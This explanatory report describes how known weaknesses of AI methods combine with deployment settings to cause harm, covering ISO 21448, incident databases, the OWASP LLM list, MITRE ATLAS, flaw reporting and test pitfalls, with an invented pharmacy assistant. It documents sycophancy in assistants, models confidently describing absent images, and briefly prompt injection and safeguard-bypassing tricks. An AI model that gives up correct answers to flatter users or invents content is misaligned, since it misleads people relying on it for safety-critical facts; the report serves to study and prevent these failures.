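# Accounting for known weaknesses of AI methods and the settings that turn them into harm

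## How a known weakness and a setting combine to cause harm

Every method for building artificial intelligence has weaknesses that researchers have documented. Image classifiers lose accuracy on pictures unlike those in their training data, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Often these weaknesses do no damage, because nothing in the setting triggers them or because nobody acts on the mistakes. They cause harm when a system is used in a setting where they matter, such as a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. Accounting for known weaknesses means looking for both these weaknesses and the settings where they matter before release, working out how they combine, and then changing the system, limiting its use or holding it back. This is the job of developers, who build a model or system, and deployers, who put it to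 use in a product or organisation. Users are the people who interact with the result.

### Harm without a fault

Engineers long treated safety mainly as preventing breakdowns. The carmakers' standard for this, ISO 26262, covers faulty hardware and software and assumes that the car's specified behaviour is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, uses potholes as an example of what the standard misses. If nobody specified that the car must slow for a bad surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, and engineers who follow ISO 26262 alone will add no protection against it.

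The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addressed this gap in a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers systems that behave hazardously without having a fault, and ISO specifically names machine learning as a technology to which this applies. The standard divides the cause of such behavior into two parts. A *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming in the system, either an omission in the specification or a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's limited range. A *triggering condition* is the specific circumstance that activates the shortcoming. A working group was drafting a second edition in July 2026, so details may change.

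*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. On a straight road, the car follows traffic safely. On a curve with a slower car ahead in the lane, the radar detects that car late, the system brakes late, and the two cars collide. The radar and software are the same on both roads, and neither is broken.

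Late braking does not necessarily lead to injury. ISO treats the surrounding traffic and the driver's failure to regain control as factors that contribute to harm but are not its source. Sometimes harm requires several shortcomings at once. In one of ISO's examples, a motorway assistant steers wrongly under one condition, and a camera that should detect an inattentive driver fails to do so under another. Harm requires both conditions to occur while the driver is looking away. Testers can easily miss such combinations because trying each factor alone produces no accident.

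Often nobody can repair a known weakness. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement with certainty, and intensive testing will always turn up violations. They conclude that ISO 26262's rule of resolving every identified error does not suit such components, and that engineers have to estimate how often the failure will occur and how bad it will be. They also criticise ISO 21448 for being vague about how developers of highly automated cars should break down a risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its parts.

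*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) makes the case for the central idea of the car standard ISO 21448, contrasting it with the older focus on failures and the unspoken assumption that a system working as intended is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the approach as particularly relevant to general-purpose AI but notes that extending it there needs more work. Security is one area where the fit is poor. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, which have their own standard, but that separation is hard to maintain for a language model that reads strangers' emails. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text to make the model follow their instructions, and that text acts as a triggering condition.

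### The terms, in one example

In this invented example, a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about doses, side effects and combinations of medicines. The assistant runs on a language model that the chain buys from an AI company. The AI company is the model's developer, the chain is the deployer and the customers are the users. No pharmacist reads the answers before customers see them.

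| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | A documented way in which a method or model fails even when people build and run it as designed | Language models sometimes present a false statement as fact (hallucination) |
| Setting | The people, data, tools, stakes and surroundings in which a system works | Customers at home, some of them elderly and on several medicines |
| Triggering condition | A feature of the setting that makes a weakness show itself | A question about a medicine newer than the model's training data |
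| Distribution shift | A difference between the data behind a model's construction or testing and the data it meets in use | Testers typed correct generic names; customers misspell brand names |
| Foreseeable misuse | Use the developer did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour | A parent asks for the adult dose and halves it for a child |
| Malicious misuse | Deliberate use of a system to do harm, against the developer's intention | Someone asks for help wording a forged prescription |
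| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | A wrong dose stands on a customer's screen |
| Harm | Injury or loss that people suffer | The customer takes the dose and falls ill |
| Risk | How likely a hazard is to cause harm, taken together with how severe the harm would be | Errors about a blood thinner carry more risk than equally frequent errors about a skin cream |

Some analysts turn the last of these into a single number, expected harm, by multiplying probability by severity. This helps in comparing hazards, but a frequent nuisance and a rare death can get the same score.

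Writers use "misuse" in opposite senses. ISO's definition leaves out intent to harm altogether. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "AI misuse" only for people who intend harm. ISO also distinguishes misuse that sets off the hazardous behaviour from misuse that removes a protection. A driver who switches on a motorway function in town, where the car then ignores a stop sign, has set off the failure. A driver who falls asleep has not caused the car to steer wrongly, but can no longer correct it. In the pharmacy, a customer who ignores the advice to check with a pharmacist also removes a protection, and better answers to typical questions would not change that behaviour.

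The limit of foreseeable misuse is less clear than the definitions suggest. For *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for the US road-safety agency, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) interviewed industry experts who excluded from it deliberate abuse, such as fixing an object to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. But a driver who does this means no harm, and any developer can expect the trick once it is common, so it is foreseeable misuse under the definition in the table.

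### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the standard's numbering. This report adds the pharmacy cases as illustrations.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: routine questions that the assistant answers correctly in tests | Area 4: unusual questions that nobody tried and that it would answer correctly |
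| Hazardous | Area 2: the team has seen it confuse two medicines with similar names | Area 3: it gives wrong doses when customers mix two languages, and nobody has noticed |

The work aims to shrink the known hazardous area and to move cases out of the unknown one. Becker and colleagues describe how scenarios move between the areas. When testers or analysts discover an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes a known hazardous one, so a longer list of known hazards can be a sign of progress. When engineers then add a countermeasure and demonstrate that it works, the scenario counts as known and safe. The countermeasure may be a better design or a restriction on use that narrows the operational design domain, the written statement of the conditions under which a system should work properly. Staying inside that domain does not guarantee safety. A car on a motorway in good weather, exactly as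 specified, can still meet glare that its camera cannot handle.

Counting scenarios is a poor measure of success because one hazard that customers meet daily can pose more risk than fifty that they meet once a decade. Yang, Di and colleagues write in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* that, under the draft standard's goal, developers should reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in both hazardous areas to an acceptable level and argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

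Discovering triggering conditions is the harder part. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed combined structured brainstorming, road tests and simulation, and used surprises on the road as patterns for many simulated variations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate some of this. AI generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages, a simulator runs a navigation system through each one, and the program flags any layout in which the system breaks a safety limit. Others can then use the stored layout to reproduce the triggering condition. This kind of search can only find what the simulator can represent, and the experts agreed that the unknown hazardous area is unlikely ever to be empty. Any hazards left in that area are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures.

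### Known to whom?

Becker and colleagues take "known" to mean known to the system's designers, as though the designers were one person. In a real company, knowledge of a weakness can sit in the research literature, with one team that met it during testing, or with the people who decide on release, and it doesn't spread automatically. A test team can go years without reading about a published weakness, or it can record a failure in its own files while executives approve the launch. In both cases somebody could have acted, but the company behaves as though the scenario were unknown. The test team can close the first gap by reading the literature, but closing the second requires a written record that reaches the people with authority to delay a release.

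The literature is also less specific than a release decision requires. ISO recommends calling a shortcoming "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Language models are well known to hallucinate, but only a test of a particular assistant can show whether it misstates the dose of a particular blood thinner.

Companies also have to share knowledge with each other. Conrad and Schildbach describe ISO's arrangement for suppliers who build a component without knowing every car it will go into. The supplier documents its assumptions about use, the triggering conditions it has found, and the shortcomings they activate, and the carmaker checks whether those assumptions hold in its own vehicle. The AI company that sells a model to the pharmacy chain is in a similar position, but its model may go into thousands of unrelated products, so its assumptions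 about use are less detailed.

The people a system harms are sometimes the first to know that something is wrong. Hoffmann reports that Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed, and they complained. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the cause until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Because this was a plain software error, it is more a case of stranded knowledge than of a documented weakness.

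### What recorded incidents show

Hoffmann tried to learn from many such cases at once, using the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. CSET researchers had already annotated over 200 of them, using a framework that requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann derived six recurring mechanisms from these annotated incidents. They had not been chosen at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to see whether the mechanisms still fitted.

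Three of the mechanisms involve intent. In *harm by design*, the developer builds the system to do harm, as with apps that produce fake nude images of real people. In *AI misuse*, the user uses an ordinary system to do harm, as when forum members used a voice generator to imitate celebrities saying hateful things. *Attacks on AI systems* exploit security flaws, often to bypass a model's safeguards.

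The unintentional mechanisms fit the pattern of weakness and setting more closely. *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions and biased outputs. *Failures of human oversight* occur when the people who should catch a mistake do not. A testing company used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English exam for UK visa applicants, and the software flagged 97% of recordings. Staff who reviewed the flags still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. *Integration harm* occurs when a system works as intended but in a context that does not suit it. After Chicago's police adopted a gunfire detector, it sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they took longer to reach emergency callers.

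AI failures were the largest group in the random sample, with 89 of 200 incidents. For another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, since outsiders rarely know which model a harmful product uses. The AI failure category includes both software faults, like the one in Arkansas, and limits of the technology, and it does not show whether anyone had documented the problem beforehand. So 89 should not be taken as the number of incidents in which a setting turned a known weakness into harm.

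Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and that context and governance matter more. Hoffmann supports this with a series of cases in which narrow, single-purpose systems did serious damage, but did not compute a correlation. Incident counts also cannot yield a rate of harm without figures for how widely each kind of system was used. The cases show that systems with modest capabilities can do serious harm, but they are much weaker evidence that greater capability adds little risk, particularly for systems more powerful than any in the database at the time.

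Hoffmann acknowledges that because the database depends on journalists, it overrepresents striking stories and topics of current debate, and probably underrepresents quiet integration harms. Damage that builds up without a single newsworthy event, such as pupils relying on AI until they learn less, hardly appears. Hoffmann also classed borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which raises the unintentional share. A deployer can use the six mechanisms to decide what to look for, but their proportions in the database don't show how likely each one is in its own product.

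## Compiling the list of known weaknesses

A team working on a particular system starts by listing the known weaknesses of similar systems. Nobody publishes a complete list. Researchers, security specialists, journalists and developers each record the failures they find in their own work, so the team has to combine these sources and notice what they leave out.

### What an entry contains

A usable entry gives the mechanism of the failure, the evidence, the conditions that trigger it, a measured rate, the state of any fix and the date it was last checked. If the entry is only the word "hallucination", a tester can't tell what to try or what result to expect.

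Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why the rate matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so the vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one missed email but a lot from a repeatable way to get past the filter. For some failures a single case is too many, and the team has to decide which. Recording the date also matters, according to the paper, because users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they have, and nobody can reproduce a failure once the developer has fixed it.

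The pharmacy chain from the earlier example might write the entry below for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The chain and its test results are fictional, but the research is real. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched their own views.

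| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Sycophancy: the assistant gives up a correct answer to agree with the customer |
| Mechanism | Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of answers. People favour answers that agree with them, so training rewards agreement |
| Evidence | Sharma and colleagues' tests of five assistants; OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025; the chain's own test |
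| Triggering conditions | The customer states a belief before asking, objects to a correct answer, or mentions a doctor who said otherwise |
| Measured rate | Testers objected once to each of 400 correct answers about doses. The assistant gave up 36 of them, or 9% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 12%). Supplier's October 2026 version, through the chain's website |
| State of any fix | Partial. Telling the model to keep to the official dose table lowered the rate from 15% |
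| Last checked | 1 December 2026. Repeat when the supplier changes the model |

The 9% figure comes from testers who objected once, politely. A worried customer who objects three times may get a worse result, so the entry records how the testers objected as well as how often they succeeded.

### Systems that do not work

Research papers usually explain mechanisms better than other sources, but laboratory conditions can mislead. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes image models that researchers had tested on artificial distortions but that still failed under real changes in lighting or pose. It also cites criticism that some research on hostile inputs ignores what real attackers are likely to do. The developer may also have replaced a model by the time a paper about it appears.

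They mainly argue that debates about AI ethics tend to assume a system works and go straight to whether its use is fair, although many products on sale do not do what their makers promise. To show how products fail, they started from more than 800 cases in AIAAIC, a repository that journalists help to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and grouped them by cause.

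| Category | Kinds of failure | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Researchers announced software that would infer "criminality" from a face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | Idaho based a formula for disability support on records so faulty that its builders had to discard two-thirds of them |
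| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness; hostile attack; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | Amazon promoted face recognition to police with a lower match threshold than it later said they should use |

Engineering can't fix an impossible task, so it calls for a different response from the other weaknesses. Some tasks are impossible because the outcome to be predicted has no plausible connection to the data, as with predicting criminality from faces. Others are impossible because the necessary data is missing. Raji and her colleagues put much predictive policing in this second group. It would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police records also reflect where officers patrol and which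 victims come forward. A team whose project is impossible for either reason should consider stopping before it lists any other weaknesses.

Communication failures are easy to overlook because the weakness lies in what the buyer believes about the model. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product on its default setting, the product falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but at least one police customer had not known the default needed changing.

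The categories overlap. Hoffmann treats the English exam that flagged 97% of recordings as a failure of human oversight, whereas Raji and colleagues classify it as poor design, because its designers put far more effort into catching cheats than into protecting people who were wrongly accused. Both readings are reasonable, so a team with a similar product should write two entries. The taxonomy gives no rates and its cases predate the wide use of chatbots, so it works best as a set of questions to ask about a new product.

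### Security lists and incident records

Security specialists revise their lists more often. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, maintains a well-known one for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

| Rank | Weakness | What goes wrong |
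|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential or personal data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | Someone has tampered with a model, dataset or component from outside |
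| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or model changes distort the results |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users or attackers run up computing costs without limit |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces false or misleading output that looks credible |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions and other text meant only for the model |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers plant or extract material in the store of documents that the model searches |
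| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. This time OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, which the security company ReversingLabs says came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, another security vendor.

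The rankings by vote and by incidents differ most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, and incident numbers alone are not enough to tell which is true. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh.

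Neither ranking measures how much a weakness matters in a team's own product. The pharmacy's assistant only answers questions, so excessive agency poses little risk, but misinformation could put a customer in hospital. If the chain later lets the assistant place orders, excessive agency will matter more, and the team will also need OWASP's separate list for AI agents (systems that use tools and take actions), first published in December 2025.

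The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a more detailed catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. It also introduced a grade for the strength of the evidence, which a team can copy into an entry's evidence field. The grade "feasible", for instance, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so a team should note which release it used.

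*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, is more abstract. It sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps a team decide which attacks apply to its system. For example, someone who can only type questions into the pharmacy's website has fewer options than someone who can alter the documents the assistant reads.

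ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy both assume an attacker. Neither covers a medical model that loses accuracy at a new hospital, so a team that relied only on security lists would miss that weakness.

Incident databases record what has gone wrong in real use, including harm without an attacker. Their entries often describe the outcome in detail but barely explain the mechanism, because a journalist can interview a person who lost benefits but can seldom inspect the software. A team can search for incidents in its line of business and work back to the weakness, but it will not find failures that no customer noticed or that a company settled quietly.

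### What developers write about their own models

Large developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the tests they ran and the problems they found. The card is often a deployer's only source of failure rates for the exact model it is buying. But the developer chooses which tests to run and report, and can't test every product that customers will build.

Smaller developers write model cards, shorter documents that they share with a model. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2024. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had such a section.

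About 85% of those sections (54,448) contained nothing of substance, and in 52,983 of them the developer had left Hugging Face's template asking for the information. That leaves 9,668 cards with real content, about 2% of all the cards. Many were duplicates, and removing them left 2,672. The team used the language model GPT-4o to extract individual risks, checked samples by hand, and merged similar risks into a catalogue of 2,863.

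The share of cards with a risk section fell over time. It was 17% in a snapshot from October 2022. Rao and her colleagues suspect that the share fell because many newer models are adapted from older ones, and developers reuse the older models' risk sections. This copying is risky because adapting a model can change its weaknesses.

The quality of the entries varies widely. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes", while others recorded that it struggled with texts over 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with compression marks in JPEG images, or with recognising fear among other emotions. A tester can act on any of these specific warnings immediately. These details are the most useful part of the catalogue for a deployer choosing between open models. An empty risk section does not indicate whether a model is safe.

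Rao and colleagues then compared developers' concerns with two other collections: 967 risks from researchers' frameworks, which the MIT Risk Repository brings together, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). These categories account for 27% and 24% of recorded incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. The other five categories show larger differences:

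| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

These shares come from three very different collections, and a risk can be important even if it accounts for few incidents. Slow harms seldom reach incident databases, so Rao and her colleagues regard the researchers' attention to social and economic harm as foresight. The developers' column covers only models on Hugging Face, 62% of which are language models. It also includes repeated mentions, so a warning that many people copied counts more than one that a developer wrote after a test.

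### Why fraud and manipulation go missing

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the recorded incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and her colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglect such harms because they depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict. Their figures support this conclusion much better for developers than for researchers, whose 17% for malicious use is not far below the 22% in the incidents. The database's bias towards striking stories may inflate that 22%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between it and the developers' 4%.

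The way the question is asked probably contributes too. A developer who fills in a section called "limitations" thinks of what the model does badly, but fraud relies on something it does well. For example, a video generator that produces a convincing face is working as designed. Raji and her colleagues' taxonomy has the same gap because they included only cases in which the technology had failed.

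When developers do mention the danger, they tend to describe only the output. One catalogue entry for a video model reads "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a romance scam, a fake political endorsement or no harm at all. Rao and her colleagues recommend that every description of a risk state at least the situation and context in which harm might occur. A team can apply this by adding its system's useful capabilities to the list of weaknesses and noting who might use each capability against whom. An entry such as "Imitates a voice from a short recording; a caller could pose as a customer's grandchild and ask for money" is specific enough for testers and designers to act on.

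### Reports from outsiders

Customers and independent researchers often find failures that the developer's own testers missed. Software companies have long handled such discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the vendor gets time to fix the problem before the public hears about it. Cattell and colleagues argue that this process must be adapted for AI. The standard definition of a vulnerability requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a hiring model biased against women may damage none of them.

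Under the proposed alternative, coordinated *flaw* disclosure, a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state both in an extended model card, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a report is valid. But developers write the scope themselves and may list known limitations in it, so a company could dismiss a report of hallucination because its card already mentions hallucination. The proposal would, however, let the scope grow to include common uses that the developer did not foresee.

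Another difficulty is that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, as Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Developers use similar methods and overlapping data, and thousands of products may run on one model. A trick that gets round one chatbot's safeguards may therefore work on its competitors, but the person who finds it usually tells only one company.

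*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. AI developers ran four of them (two at OpenAI, one each at Anthropic and Google). The other eight were run by the security bodies CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE ATLAS, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme 0DIN, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, the AI Vulnerability Database and the OECD. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

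Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since merely possessing such evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory:

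- an identifier for the reporter
- the system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- a timestamp

Once the reporter has named the affected system, the program suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases to send the report to. The reporter decides which to include, and can also download the report and send it manually. Other organisations' software can read the file, so recipients do not have to retype it into their own forms.

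At its launch in July 2026, this routing was mostly a plan. Zhu and colleagues write that the demo delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produces a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. The 49 experts its designers consulted came mainly from North America and Europe.

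The short form also makes it harder to compile a list of weaknesses, because reporters can leave out the steps to reproduce a flaw and how often it occurs. These details are optional as a compromise between reporters, who wanted a simple form, and recipients, who wanted a thorough one. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, since the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. A deployer that finds a report about its supplier's model may therefore learn that a weakness exists without learning whether its own product has it.

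## Testing whether your own system has the weakness

Most teams already test their system on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. The score estimates how often the model will be right on more data of the same kind. But developers usually take the training and held-out data from the same hospitals, websites or customers, so any peculiarity in how the data was collected appears in both, and a model can rely on it and still score well.

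### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays is a standard example. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many archived X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. Training favours any feature that reduces errors, and a drain can be easier to detect than the collapse itself. The model scores well on the held-out X-rays because they come from the same archive and show drains too. In use, it may miss the untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large public collections of chest X-rays fell once the researchers excluded images with drains.

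The best-known early study of the problem, published by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee in 2021, concerned COVID-19. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes how, in the first year of the pandemic, many researchers combined several X-ray collections and reported detection rates far above human performance. DeGrave and his colleagues trained detectors in the same way, taking the COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. They measured performance by AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The detectors scored above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The researchers then examined which parts of an image affected a detector's output, and used a second network to alter images until that output changed. They found that text markers at the edge of the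 image and the position of the patient's shoulders both affected the result. They also warned that testing at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the new hospital's images can contain the same one.

Language models that accept images have a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the pictures and 38% without them, while random guessing would get 20%. GPT-4o had the worst score without pictures, 3%, because it usually refused to answer, which is what a clinic would prefer.

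In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and models often described the missing images in confident detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, without access to the X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

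The 70–80% figure overstates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 75% on four-option questions with images, and guesses at random without them, still keeps a third of its accuracy. A good score without images also doesn't prove that a model ignores them when it has them, since GPT-5 gained 28 points from the images in Gu and colleagues' test. The text-only result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a held-out score on that benchmark cannot establish that a model reads X-rays at all.

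### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it will not have in use. Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays of each patient and a developer splits the images at random into training and test sets. Most patients will then appear in both sets, and the model can do well on the test by recognising a person's ribs. Leakage can also happen before the split, such as when a developer fills gaps in the data with averages calculated from all the records, including the test records. An input can also reveal the answer. A model that predicts high blood pressure from a patient's medicines will do very well if those include drugs for high blood pressure.

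*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews from 17 research fields and reported leakage or related errors in 329 papers. One radiology review found problems in all 62 papers it examined, and one neuropsychiatry review found them in 53 of 100. Several reviews did not record how many papers they examined, so the total of 329 can't be turned into an error rate for science as a whole.

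Kapoor and Narayanan sorted leakage into eight types and examined research on predicting civil wars. Of 12 papers they checked, four claimed that complex machine learning clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

When benchmark questions and answers end up in a language model's training data, they usually come from the vast amounts of web text that developers train on. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming a benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the training data included its questions or similar ones. A deployer can rarely inspect its supplier's training data, but it can write its own test questions, keep them off the web, and include facts that became public after the model's training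 ended.

A team can also cause leakage through its own decisions. Suppose the pharmacy chain had used the same 400 conversations to test ten wordings of its instruction to keep to the official dose table, and kept the best. Part of the improvement would be luck, and the chain would need new conversations to measure the real rate.

### Underspecification

A developer who seems to have avoided shortcuts and leakage may still not know how the model will behave. Training starts from random numbers and presents the examples in a random order, so each run produces a slightly different model. Many of these models fit the data equally well but can disagree about inputs that the data hardly cover. This problem is called underspecification, because the training data and the test score together do not determine which model the developer gets.

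D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. All of them classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, with almost no variation. On coarsely pixelated images, their accuracy varied more than ten times as much. The researchers found similar patterns in medical models, including detectors of diabetic eye disease that performed alike on standard images but differed on images from a type of camera not used in training.

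In Gu and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored nearly the same on questions from the journal *JAMA*, 84.84% and 84.75%, but without the images Gemini lost 9.91 points and o3 lost 2.10. This comparison doesn't strictly test underspecification, because the models come from different companies and aren't retrained versions of one model. It does show that similar scores give a buyer little basis for choosing between two products.

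A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, because retraining may add or remove a weakness even when the code, data and held-out score stay the same.

### Building a stress test

A stress test is built to provoke a particular weakness. It begins with a prediction that a tester can check and that could turn out false, such as "The assistant will give the wrong dose more often when a customer misspells the medicine's name." This specifies both the trigger and the expected failure, whereas "The assistant may struggle with spelling" is too vague to test. Before running the test, the team should write down the prediction and how large an effect would matter.

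Next the testers make pairs of questions that differ only in that feature. Such pairs are hard to make. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason about medical exam questions or recognise familiar answers. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B had the largest, from 55 to 29.

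The researchers interpreted the drop as a sign of pattern matching. But besides removing a familiar answer, the change added one that a model can choose confidently only after ruling out all the others, and some models may avoid such options. A useful control would replace a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers". If accuracy fell there too, the wording would be part of the cause.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only one thing. They noticed that the correct option in a medical question is often the longest or most specific. They edited the options in 306 such questions to remove this difference, but kept the picture, the question and the correct answer. They ran each version 20 times per model. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. It fell by 4.77 points when they removed telltale words about location or direction, and by 3.50 points when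 they rewrote wrong options that contained giveaways such as "always" or "never".

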